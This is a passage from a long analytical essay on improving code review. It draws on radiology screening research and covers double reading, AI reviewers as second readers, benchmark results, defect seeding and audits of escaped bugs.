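This experiment mostly tested whether people would change a rating, not whether they would overlook something. Reading first may do more to keep people from missing problems than to keep them from abandoning a correct judgment. *Sharper Screening*, an account of the eye-tracking study of 150 mammograms, reports that radiologists tended to look at more of the breast before switching on the AI's marks, then concentrated on the marked areas. A code reviewer who reads the whole diff first will have looked at code that the AI didn't comment on, but could still drop a real concern after seeing that the AI didn't flag it.

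People do sometimes abandon correct judgements in this way. In Aubreville (2026), *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a judgement they had got right on their own because of wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

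People can also be right to change their minds after seeing an AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms themselves before seeing the AI's output. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. A code reviewer who goes back to the code and finds the bug has used the tool well and learned more than one who only feels more certain.

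The prediction that reading the code before the AI's comments will help reviewers find defects the AI missed is therefore plausible but weakly supported. It is most likely to hold for large changes, where the AI's comments might otherwise determine which files reviewers read carefully. It could fail if reviewers read less carefully because they know an AI review is coming.

To test both predictions, an experimenter could plant two defects in a change and write an AI review that reports only one. One group of reviewers would see the AI review first, another would see it only after submitting their own comments, and a third would never see it. If the first group found the unreported defect as often as the third, the AI's omission would have done no harm. If the second group found it no more often than the first, reviewing the code before seeing the AI review would offer no protection. The experimenter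 should also include changes without defects and keep the comments reviewers made before seeing the AI review, to show which ones they later withdrew.

A team would need only about 37 reviews per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the mammogram readers' fall from 71% to 39%. It would need about 7,400 per group to have the same chance of detecting the difference between the two orders in Pesapane's experiment, and an effect that small would hardly justify changing how the team works.

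## What a second reader adds

Having a second person read the same case is another way to catch one reader's misses. European breast screening programmes usually do this for every woman, so there is plenty of evidence on how much a second reader helps and how many extra false alarms result.

### Ways of combining two readings

Double reading is blinded when neither reader knows the other's opinion. Blinded second readers recall more women and find more cancers than those who can see the first reader's result, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*. British systems nonetheless let second readers see that result. In code review, a second reviewer can usually see earlier comments and approvals, so code review is rarely blinded.

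The readers also need a rule for disagreements. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes several. Under the simplest, an objection from either reader is enough. In consensus reading, the two discuss the case and agree on an answer. In arbitration, a third reader examines the disagreement and decides. The third reader can also cast a deciding vote by judging the case without knowing what the others disagreed about.

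Quekel and colleagues compared some of these methods for finding lung cancer on 100 chest X-rays. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Cancers reported | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 33% | 8% | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Two separate readers, either can object | 46% | 13% | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| Two readers together, by consensus | 37% | 8% | 1.07 | 0.87 |

Letting either reader flag a case caught the most cancers, but mainly because it lowered the criterion for flagging. A single reader with the original d′ and the same lower criterion would have reported about 45% of the cancers and raised false alarms in 14% of the other cases. A team that lets any reviewer block a change may therefore gain little over persuading one reviewer to object more readily.

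### When both readers miss the same case

Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss a defect 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%. In practice, readers tend to miss the same cases. The error correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if one reader's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always miss the same defects. When both readers catch a share p:

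joint miss rate = (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the joint miss rate for independent errors. The second is the covariance of the two readers' misses, which is ρ multiplied by the variance of a single reader's misses, p(1 − p). If p is 0.7 and ρ is 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.084, or about 17%, so the pair catches about 83%.

Dividing the joint miss rate by 1 − p gives the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader also misses. The second reader therefore catches the rest:

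share of the first reader's misses caught = p(1 − ρ)

In the example, the second reader catches 70% of all defects but only 42% of those the first reader missed.

Readers' errors can be correlated even if the readers never communicate, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that half of all defects are easy, with each reviewer catching 95% of them, and half are hard, with each catching 45%. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall. But two reviewers working separately both miss about 30% of the hard defects and almost none of the easy ones, so together they catch 85%, not 91%. When difficulty is the only cause, the correlation is:

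ρ = (variance of the miss rate across cases) / p(1 − p)

Here it is 0.0625 / 0.21, or about 0.3. Shared training or a misleading description that both reviewers believe would make it higher.

Difficulty also affects how well each rule works. In the table below, each reader raises false alarms on 10% of sound changes, independently of the others.

| Rule | Defects caught, independent errors | Defects caught, half easy and half hard | Sound changes questioned |
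|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 70% | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two can object | 91% | 85% | 19% |
| Both must object | 49% | 55% | 1% |
| Third reader decides disagreements | 78% | 71% | 3% |

A deciding vote greatly reduces false alarms, but in the third column it hardly increases the number of defects caught. It makes the hard defects slightly more likely to escape, because most readers miss them and usually outvote the one who notices. An arbitrator who looks at the specific objection may do better, since a defect can be much easier to recognise once somebody has pointed it out.

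### Measured gains in screening

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018). Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's opinion, and either could call the woman back for more tests. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82 but also added 530 false alarms, about 6.5 for each extra cancer.

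Neither radiologist detected another 168 cancers. Doctors diagnosed 162 of these in the two years after screening, and a recheck of cases flagged by the staff who took the images found the other six. If all 168 count as misses, the first reader caught 71% of the cancers and the pair caught 81%. The second reader found only 33% of the 250 cancers the first had missed. If the two readers were equally good, this implies a correlation of about 0.54 between their errors.

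That correlation is probably too high, because many of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that reviewers can see 20–25% of them in hindsight. If a quarter of the 162 were visible, the correlation falls to about 0.23. Readers may also be less careful when they know that someone else will check the case, so the first reader's 71% might have been higher without a second reader.

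The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) compare single reading with double reading by consensus or arbitration. Per 100,000 mammograms, double reading found 37 more cancers, and 48 fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds. It also produced 443 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra cancer found, although the increase in false alarms could be due to chance. Of the 20 experts who could vote on the size of the benefit, ten called it small and nine called it moderate. They noted that double reading helps more when the readers are less experienced.

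Arbitration may avoid the extra false alarms altogether. *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* combined 17 studies comparing double and single reading. In the studies with arbitration, the odds of detecting a cancer were 2–15% higher with double reading and the odds of recall were 4–8% lower, though the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies.

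*Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) describes a British screening unit where readers disagreed about 815 women over two years. After consensus meetings, the unit recalled 312 of them, 40 of whom had cancer. The other 503 avoided a recall, but some of them may have had cancer too. Two studies of other screening programmes found that women cleared by a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer before their next screening than women cleared by both readers.

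The cost of a second reading matters more in code review than in mammography screening. In 2014, a Dutch screening examination cost €66, and the radiologists accounted for less than 10% of that, so having two people read every mammogram is cheap compared with taking the images. In code review, people's reading time is already the main cost, and a second reviewer adds to it. Even in screening, Posso and colleagues found no significant increase in cancers detected and concluded that double reading wasn't cost-effective.

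### Results outside screening

Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies of double reading in ordinary clinical work, where readers disagreed in 0.4% to 22% of cases. They considered most of these rates low and suggested using systematic double reading only for high-risk examinations.

Each additional reader also tends to add fewer new findings than the one before. In a study of lung nodules on CT scans, one reader found 64% of the nodules, two found 79% and three found 87%. If the readers' errors had been independent, two readers would have found 87% and three would have found 95%.

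A second reader may be more useful if their expertise differs from the first reader's. In 841 patients with colorectal cancer, the original readings of chest scans had a sensitivity of 74%, while a chest specialist's readings had a sensitivity of 92% with no increase in false alarms. Similarly, for code that handles passwords, a security engineer may be a better second reviewer than another member of the team that requested the change.

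### AI as one of the readers

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

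| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the rate with AI wasn't more than 20% higher, which it was designed to test. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that with AI, radiologists also had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers.

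Most of the additional cancers behind the higher sensitivity would probably not have been noticed within two years. Lund University counts 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI thus found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Finding the additional cancers early may still have helped the women, but some might never have caused harm.

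MASAI also can't show which part of the procedure helped, because it changed the number of readers and gave them AI marks at the same time. The ScreenTrustCAD study, also in Sweden, kept the readings separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and cases the AI scored as risky went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them. One radiologist and the AI together detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

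AI can find some of the cancers that both human readers miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 old mammograms from England's screening service and found that it detected 25% of the interval cancers. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32%. But when the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, they had to adjust its threshold because the images differed from the old ones. This is a reason for software teams to check an AI reviewer on their own code, even if it has already performed well elsewhere.

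The July 2026 version of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests using AI to support two human readers, but not replacing double reading with a single reader supported by AI. It rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial of AI as the second reader is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites.

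### Giving low-risk cases fewer readings

Triage uses a risk score to decide how many people read a case. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only the cases the AI rated high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found would have been missed.

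The benefit of triage also depends on whether radiologists use the time they save to find more cancers. *Triage with AI* applied a risk model to 114,229 past mammograms. At a threshold that removed 75% of them from radiologists' workload, 141 cancers that radiologists would have caught went unread. If radiologists had detected 30% more cancers in the remaining cases, the net loss would have been 121. At a stricter threshold that removed 36%, the loss would have been 30 cancers without that improvement and none with it. The 30% improvement is an assumption, so the stricter threshold leads to no net loss only if radiologists detect many more cancers when they have fewer mammograms to read.

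A software team that sends low-risk changes to an AI reviewer alone would be taking a similar risk. It would also find it harder to tell whether the risk was justified, because there is no follow-up screening for code.

### Two people reviewing the same code

*Looks Fine to Me*, the experiment with six silent defects, has a table of results for each defect, which makes it possible to estimate how much a second programmer might add. Participants resolved 39% of the defects. If every two people who worked on the same defect were paired, at least one of them would have resolved it about 61% of the time on average, compared with 63% if the defects had been equally difficult. The implied correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

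A second person would therefore have helped a lot, but not with every defect. The success rate would have risen from 75% to 95% for the ignored refunds, but only from 8% to 17% for the wrongly merged classes. Six defects are too few for a reliable estimate of the correlation, and they were all designed to be reasonably solvable. Real defects probably vary more in difficulty, which would make the correlation higher. Colleagues on the same team also share assumptions that randomly paired strangers don't.

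Adding reviewers is especially inefficient when none of them is looking for the right kind of problem. In Braz and colleagues' security experiment, 3% of reviewers without security instructions found the password leak, compared with 46% of those with them. If uninstructed reviewers work separately and each has a 3% chance of finding the leak, it takes about 20 of them to reach a 46% chance that at least one does. The 3% was a single person, so the estimate of 20 is very rough, but a second uninstructed reviewer would clearly have helped much less than a sentence about security in the instructions.

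Yang and colleagues note that records from real projects also link review by more people to fewer defects after release. Projects with more reviewers may be better run in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra reviewers prevented the defects.

### A review agent as the second reader

CRBugBench, a benchmark Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, measures how often AI reviewers find bugs that people have confirmed. In half of its 1,000 open-source tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half, people found and fixed it later. The AI reviewer receives the original change without being told that it has a bug, and succeeds if one of its five most important comments identifies the bug.

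The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merge and 64.2% of those they found afterwards, at a cost of about $3 per change. The 64.2% is more relevant to double reading because those bugs had already got past whatever human review the project did. For comparison, the second radiologist in the Dutch study found 33% of the cancers that the first had missed.

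If a human reviewer catches 70% of the bugs, and the agent catches 64.2% of the rest, together they catch about 89%. A second human who also catches 70%, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 with the first's, would bring the total to only 83%. This comparison is biased towards the agent, because the benchmark can include only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. Some of the changes may also have had little human review, which would leave easy bugs for the agent to find.

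Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% follows from their decision to take half of the bugs from human reviews and half from later fixes, so it doesn't measure human skill. The 82.1% is the average of 100% for the first half and 64.2% for the second.

The agents' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large proprietary code repositories. Only 23% of the bugs in those repositories were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. The agents may also have lacked knowledge that the company's employees had.

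The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. The best agent made about six comments per change. At most a few of them could have been about the known bug, and the others may have been useful or wrong. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* looked at 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most about three in ten comments mentioned an important problem. The researchers identified these comments partly by keywords, so they may have missed some useful ones, and abandoned changes aren't typical.

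### Whether different models miss different bugs

A team could also use several AI reviewers. If their errors were independent, a model that finds 65.6% of bugs in one review would find 96% in three. Yang and colleagues tested combining separate reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, using another agent to merge them into one list.

| | Bugs people found before merge | Bugs people found after merge |
|---|---|---|
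| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three reviews by the same model | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| Five reviews by the same model | 70.4% | 53.6% |
| Three reviews by different models | 66.8% | 52.8% |

Three reviews cost more than three times as much as one but raised the share of bugs found by only a few percentage points. Using a mix of models, including one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, was no better than repeating the review with the same model.

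This suggests that the models' errors are strongly correlated, but the merging step also lost some correct findings. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the three models in the mixed group, found 70.0% of the pre-merge bugs in a single review, more than the group's merged list did. A team that kept every comment from every model might catch more bugs but would also have more comments to read.

A comparison of individual models gives a similar result. When Yang and colleagues switched from another model to Claude Opus 5, they lost at most 1.2% of bugs that the other model had found, so adding one of those models as a second reviewer would have helped Opus 5 very little. For other pairs, the loss was as high as 8.9%, so a second model could be more useful when neither model is clearly stronger.

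The models' failures also suggest why another review may not help. Across the six strongest models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews but correctly diagnosed the bug in only 56.2%. At most about one in ten misses happened because the agent never opened the file. The rest resemble radiologists' recognition and decision errors, which another agent reading the same file won't necessarily correct.

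Sometimes every model makes the same mistake for the same reason. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition in the code was wrong, but a comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. All the models accepted the condition as correct. Using a different model family gives little protection when every model relies on the same misleading description.

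For several models, a better prompt worked as well as more reviewers. Asking for a more comprehensive review improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by about 10%, while the best arrangement of several agents improved it by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. The prompt made little difference to Opus 5.

### Which second reader should help most

The gain from a second reader is the share of defects the first reader misses, multiplied by the share of those misses the second reader catches. A weaker reader with different blind spots can therefore be more useful than a stronger one with the same ones. Suppose the first reader catches 70% of defects. A second reader who also catches 70%, with an error correlation of 0.6, adds 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 8 percentage points. A second reader who catches only 50%, but whose errors are independent of the first reader's, adds 15 points.

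A second human should add most when they know something the first reader doesn't, such as how customers use the product or what happened the last time someone changed that part of the code. Yang and colleagues' results partly support this, since people were relatively better than agents at finding maintainability problems and relatively worse at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. A second human should also find more if they review the code without seeing the first reader's comments, as radiologists do when they can't see the first reader's findings.

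An AI reviewer should add the most when it reviews after a human, especially for defects that are visible in the diff but easy to overlook. The 64.2% result is moderate evidence for this. An AI reviewer should add less when the defect depends on unwritten requirements.

A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent that wrote the code should add the least. The agent has usually tested and revised its work, so the remaining defects are ones it didn't notice or didn't recognise as defects. A fresh review by the same model can still find some of them, because its reviews vary. But if the agent misunderstood the request, the reviewer may well misunderstand it the same way.

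This prediction about shared models is plausible but untested. The benchmark's changes date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the code, and the benchmark can't show how well a model reviews its own work. But AI products already often review code they wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 208,145 agent-written pull requests reviewed by the same product that wrote them and 45,269 reviewed by a different one. Two products can use the same underlying model, so even in the second group the reviewer may not have differed much from the writer.

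An experimenter could test these predictions by planting various defects in agent-written changes and having one person review each change. A second person, an agent using the model that wrote the change, and an agent from another model family would then review the same changes separately, without seeing the first review. If all three found the same share of the defects that the first reviewer missed, the choice of second reader wouldn't matter. The experimenter would also need to include changes without defects to measure false alarms.

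The size of this experiment depends on how many defects the first reviewer misses. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a second reader who catches 42% of those misses from one who catches 64%, each would need to review about 80 of them. If the first reviewer catches 70% of all defects, getting 80 misses requires planting about 270 defects.

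## Review procedures the evidence supports

The six steps below are the measures with the best evidence so far. Each has some support, but nobody has tested all six together or run most of the experiments that would show how well radiology's findings apply to code.

### Six steps in order of use

| Step | Grounds | Extra cost | Source of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sort changes by risk | Careful reading takes time, and a missed defect does far more harm in some changes than in others. | Low, if simple rules do most of the sorting | Radiology (mostly simulations), a little from code |
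| 2. Read the change before the AI reviewer's comments | People search less in places that a tool hasn't marked. | Low | Mostly radiology, and weak |
| 3. Make a separate pass for each named type of defect | Reviewers told to look for security problems found over four times as many. | A few minutes per type | Both |
| 4. Get an independent second read of high-risk changes | A second reader catches some of the defects the first one missed. | Another full read | Both |
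| 5. Settle disagreements by examining the objection | Sometimes only one reader notices a real defect, and a vote would overrule them. | A test, a discussion or a third reader | Mostly radiology |
| 6. Audit the defects that escaped | Reviewers rarely learn what they missed. | An hour or more per serious bug | Radiology practice |

The risk of a change depends on how much harm a defect could do and how likely reviewers are to miss it. Changes to payments, passwords or customers' data are high-risk. Changes that cover many directories are also high-risk, because Chromium OS reviewers caught fewer vulnerabilities in them. The same applies to changes to the automated tests, because weaker tests let more defects through. Changes shouldn't be sorted by risk based on the agent's description, since the agent may have misunderstood the task. Reading a sample of the low-risk changes won't quickly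 show whether the sorting works. If 900 of them contain two serious defects, a random tenth will contain neither about 80% of the time.

In the second step, an AI reviewer can still go first if its comments initially go only to the agent. The agent fixes the obvious faults, then the person reads the change and writes down their own objections before seeing any remaining comments. Reading before seeing the AI's output made little difference in the mammogram experiment that tested it, so a team that finds this order awkward probably loses little by dropping it.

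The passes in the third step should have specific targets that suit the change. "Can one customer see another's orders?" is more useful than "Is this secure?" In one pass, the reviewer should look for changes that nobody asked for. Two reviewers can also divide the types of problem between them. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment by Menneer and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for every type. But then only one person looks for each type, so both reviewers of a high-risk change should look for the most serious types.

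Reading 1,000 changes at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. A second read of the riskiest 100 adds 17 hours. Having one reviewer make two extra five-minute passes over the same 100 adds another 17.

### Why not take a vote?

A majority vote can make misses more common when defects are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for blast cells, which made up 10% of the images. Individual students missed 51.1% of the blast cells on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more.

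The arithmetic is simple for three reviewers. If each has an independent chance p of catching a defect, a majority catches it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers work independently and each has a 0.4 chance of catching a defect, the chance that a majority catches it is only 0.35. A majority vote helps only if each reviewer is more likely than not to catch the defect alone.

Code review offers a better way to settle disagreements than radiology does, because the person who objects can often write a test that fails if the objection is correct. If a test isn't practical, a third reviewer should read the objection and the relevant code before deciding.

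Tests may also be a good way to follow up weaker doubts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a search experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the prevalence effect, but the effect returned in another study when people also had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A code reviewer could name the line they trust least, then write a test for it instead of relying on their judgement. This idea is untested in code review.

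### Seeding with bursts of defects

Seeding means adding changes with known defects to the review queue, usually with feedback on whether the reviewer caught them. Reviewers then see defects more often, which should reduce the prevalence effect. A team can also use seeding to measure how many defects it misses.

Some experiments add the extra targets in bursts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes one by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated X-rays of luggage without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 other images, half with a target, and gave feedback on those. With these blocks added, people missed no more targets when targets were rare than when they were common. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the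 same.

Later studies of airport screeners and cervical smear readers found that bursts raised d′ as well as making the criterion more lenient. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the airport screeners kept their improvement when threats became rare again.

It isn't clear how long the benefit lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it fades over a few dozen images. But Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, found a longer-lasting effect in data from 803 people who judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. After a block of 80 images with 50% cancers and feedback, people were more willing to report cancer in the next block, and the shift was as large in that block's second half as in its first. The delay between blocks, sometimes a day or more, made no significant difference. Blocks with 20% cancers and feedback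 had the opposite effect, and those without feedback had no reliable effect.

### Scattering the seeds

Seeded errors also help when they are scattered through ordinary work, and scattering them interrupts reviewers less than a long exercise does. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Fifty extra displays with feedback raised the hit rate by about the same amount whether they came in one block or were spread throughout the task.

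In another of their experiments, 81 people looked for either a T or an O. Scattered seeds raised the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, and the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%.

This benefit depended on what the seeds contained. When every seed contained the same letter, people found more of that letter but no more of the other one. Eye tracking showed that people tended to look first at items resembling the letter they saw most often in the seeds. With seeds, people missed 12.5% of targets because they never looked at them, compared with 17.8% without seeds. How often they looked at a target and still missed it did not clearly change.

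A team that seeds only missing null checks may therefore get no better at finding permission errors. Seeds can help without matching real defects exactly, though. In a search experiment that Chen and Howe describe, people got better at finding a rare tool when a different tool appeared often, but frequently showing them a water bottle didn't help them find a rare gun. The eye-tracking result suggests that seeding may help less with short diffs, because reviewers look at nearly every line anyway.

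### Threat image projection

Many airports use seeding in routine work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some real bags, typically 1–4% of them. Screeners press a button when they think they see a threat, and the system tells them whether it was a projected one. Many countries require this system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who catch too few projected threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

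Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection improved at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that didn't. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways, and the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it helps.

### The blood-cell experiment

The best evidence from a working system comes from Epping and colleagues' field experiment on an app where people label medical images. The 290 participants sorted images of white blood cells and competed for prizes of up to $30. Two thirds of the images were the real work. Blast cells made up 20% of these, and participants got no feedback on them. The remaining third were seeds with feedback. Blast cells made up 20% of the seeds for about half of the participants and 50% for the others. The higher rate among seeds therefore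 raised the overall share of blast cells only from 20% to 30%.

Participants whose seeds were 20% blast cells missed roughly 35–40% of the blast cells in the real work and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. Those whose seeds were 50% blast cells missed fewer and wrongly flagged more, so their errors were more evenly balanced. Participants were assigned to the groups at random and all did the same real work, so the seeds are the likely cause.

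The experiment also had some participants estimate the probability that each cell was a blast cell instead of answering yes or no. When 20% of the seeds were blast cells, combining nine people's yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blast cells. Combining nine people's probability estimates and using the seeds to correct their tendency to be too low missed about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Correcting each person's estimates without correcting the combined result left individuals missing about 60%.

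Nine people will rarely review one code change, but a team could still ask reviewers to estimate the probability that a change is defective. If changes rated 10% likely to be defective turn out to be defective 30% of the time, the team can send more changes with that rating for a second read.

### What feedback changes

Feedback alone isn't a remedy. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift at low prevalence was 0.97 standard deviations larger in experiments with feedback on every answer than in experiments without it, although the true difference could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.86. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, also doesn't support using feedback to reduce misses of rare targets.

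These results are compatible with the benefits of seeding, because feedback shows people how common targets are. Reviewers who hear the outcome of every review will learn that nearly all changes are sound. If they get feedback mainly on seeds, half of which are defective, they will expect more defects. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, seeds helped people find the more frequently seeded letter even without feedback. Seeds helped them find the less frequently seeded letter only when they got feedback, perhaps because without it they never noticed some of the seeded targets.

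False alarms will probably rise when a team seeds code changes with defects, as they did in the blood-cell experiment and the original burst experiment. They didn't rise in Becker and colleagues' experiments, but participants there hardly ever raised false alarms, and their task of telling a T from an L is easier than telling a defect from unusual but correct code.

Chen and Howe tested whether seeding used time better than double reading. In one condition, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and seeds took the place of the second readings, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. When the targets resembled tumours, seeding increased both hits and false alarms and left d′ about the same. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial, though each experiment had only 14 main readers, none of them radiologists.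 A software team likewise has no good reason to give up second reviewers to make time for seeding.

### What seeding costs

Suppose a share p of N real changes are defective, and the team wants to raise the share to q by adding s defective seeds. Then (pN + s)/(N + s) must equal q, which gives:

s = N(q − p)/(1 − q)

For 1,000 real changes with a prevalence of 1%, the cost at ten minutes per seed is:

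| Target prevalence | Seeds needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 2 hours |
| 5% | 42 | 7 hours |
| 10% | 100 | 17 hours |
| 50% | 980 | 163 hours |

Somebody also has to make the seeds. An agent could write them easily, but a person would need to check that each contains the intended defect and looks like ordinary work. Seeds may also slow the review of real changes. In three of Becker and colleagues' four experiments, people took 5–8% longer to clear displays without a target when there were seeds. A similar slowdown would add 8 to 14 hours to the review of 1,000 changes.

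Seeding may catch few extra defects for the 17 hours it takes. If it raised the hit rate by 5.7 percentage points, as in the experiment with two letters, a team with ten serious defects per 1,000 changes would catch about 0.6 more. A second read of the riskiest 100 changes takes the same time. It would also catch about 0.6 more if those changes contained half the defects, the first reader missed 30% of them, and the second reader caught 42% of those misses. These rates come from different tasks, so the comparison is only illustrative.

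Seeding is easier to justify as a way to measure misses. If a team catches 70 of 100 seeded defects, its true hit rate for that kind of defect is probably between 60% and 79%. For a reviewer who catches 14 of 20, the range is 48% to 85%, which is too wide to judge that person's performance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data and using a large library of threats representative of those screeners need to find. A library for code should include the kinds of defects a malicious author might plant.

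Epping and colleagues recommend separate sets for measurement and feedback. Defects should be about as rare in the measurement set as in real work, but they can be much more common in the feedback set. A team that measures its reviewers on a queue with many seeded defects will probably overestimate how well they do on an ordinary queue.

### Removing seeds safely

A defect planted to test reviewers must never reach the main program. When Evans and colleagues added old mammograms to a hospital's regular workload, they kept the readings out of the official records. Only radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report learned that the case was a test.

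The safest way to seed defects for code reviewers is to put them in a complete pull request in a separate copy of the project, with a rule that blocks the merge however many people approve it. Adding a defect to a real change is riskier, because somebody has to remove it afterwards and the merged code won't be quite what the reviewer read. Coding agents should also have no access to the seeded defects. GitHub warns that agents copy patterns they find in existing code, so a seeded defect left behind could lead to a real one.

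### When reviewers recognise seeds

Seeds lose their value if reviewers can tell them from real work. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray and 8% when it appeared in a bag.

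Recognisable seeds can make a hit rate look too high. Screeners at this airport caught 88% of projected threats. If they always caught the 34% that looked unrealistic, they caught only about 82% of the rest:

(0.88 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.82

Their miss rate for realistic threats would then be 18%, not 12%. This is an upper limit, because some of the unrealistic images may have been just as hard to spot.

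A seeded pull request might stand out because it uses an old library, has no linked task or comes from an author who can't answer questions. Old changes with bugs that escaped review make realistic seeds, but a curious reviewer may find the later fix in the project's history. Evans and colleagues' clinic experiment showed that seeds can be disguised well, at least when they are rare.

Secret tests can also damage trust. The radiologists in that experiment had consented, and Chen and Howe told participants about their seeds because they would have had to tell radiologists in a clinic. A software team should tell reviewers that it uses seeds, but not which changes are seeds. If the results affect pay or promotion, reviewers have a reason to look for seeds or object to everything, so it is safer to report results, including false alarms, for the whole team. Reviewers should treat every defect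 as real until the system confirms that it is a seed, or they may dismiss a real vulnerability as a test.

### Auditing what escaped

Breast screening programmes audit interval cancers by having radiologists return to the last mammogram before the diagnosis and check whether the cancer was visible. According to Evans and colleagues, estimates of the share of cancers that radiologists missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person checking the mammogram knows about the later cancer.

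A software team can copy the audit and reduce the influence of hindsight. When a serious bug appears, someone traces it to the change that introduced it and mixes that change with about five sound ones. A developer who doesn't know about the bug then reviews them all, which takes about an hour. If they find the bug, the original reviewer could probably have found it too. If they don't, a new automated test may do more good than asking people to read more carefully. The team can also use the bug to decide what to seed in future and what reviewers should look for in separate passes.

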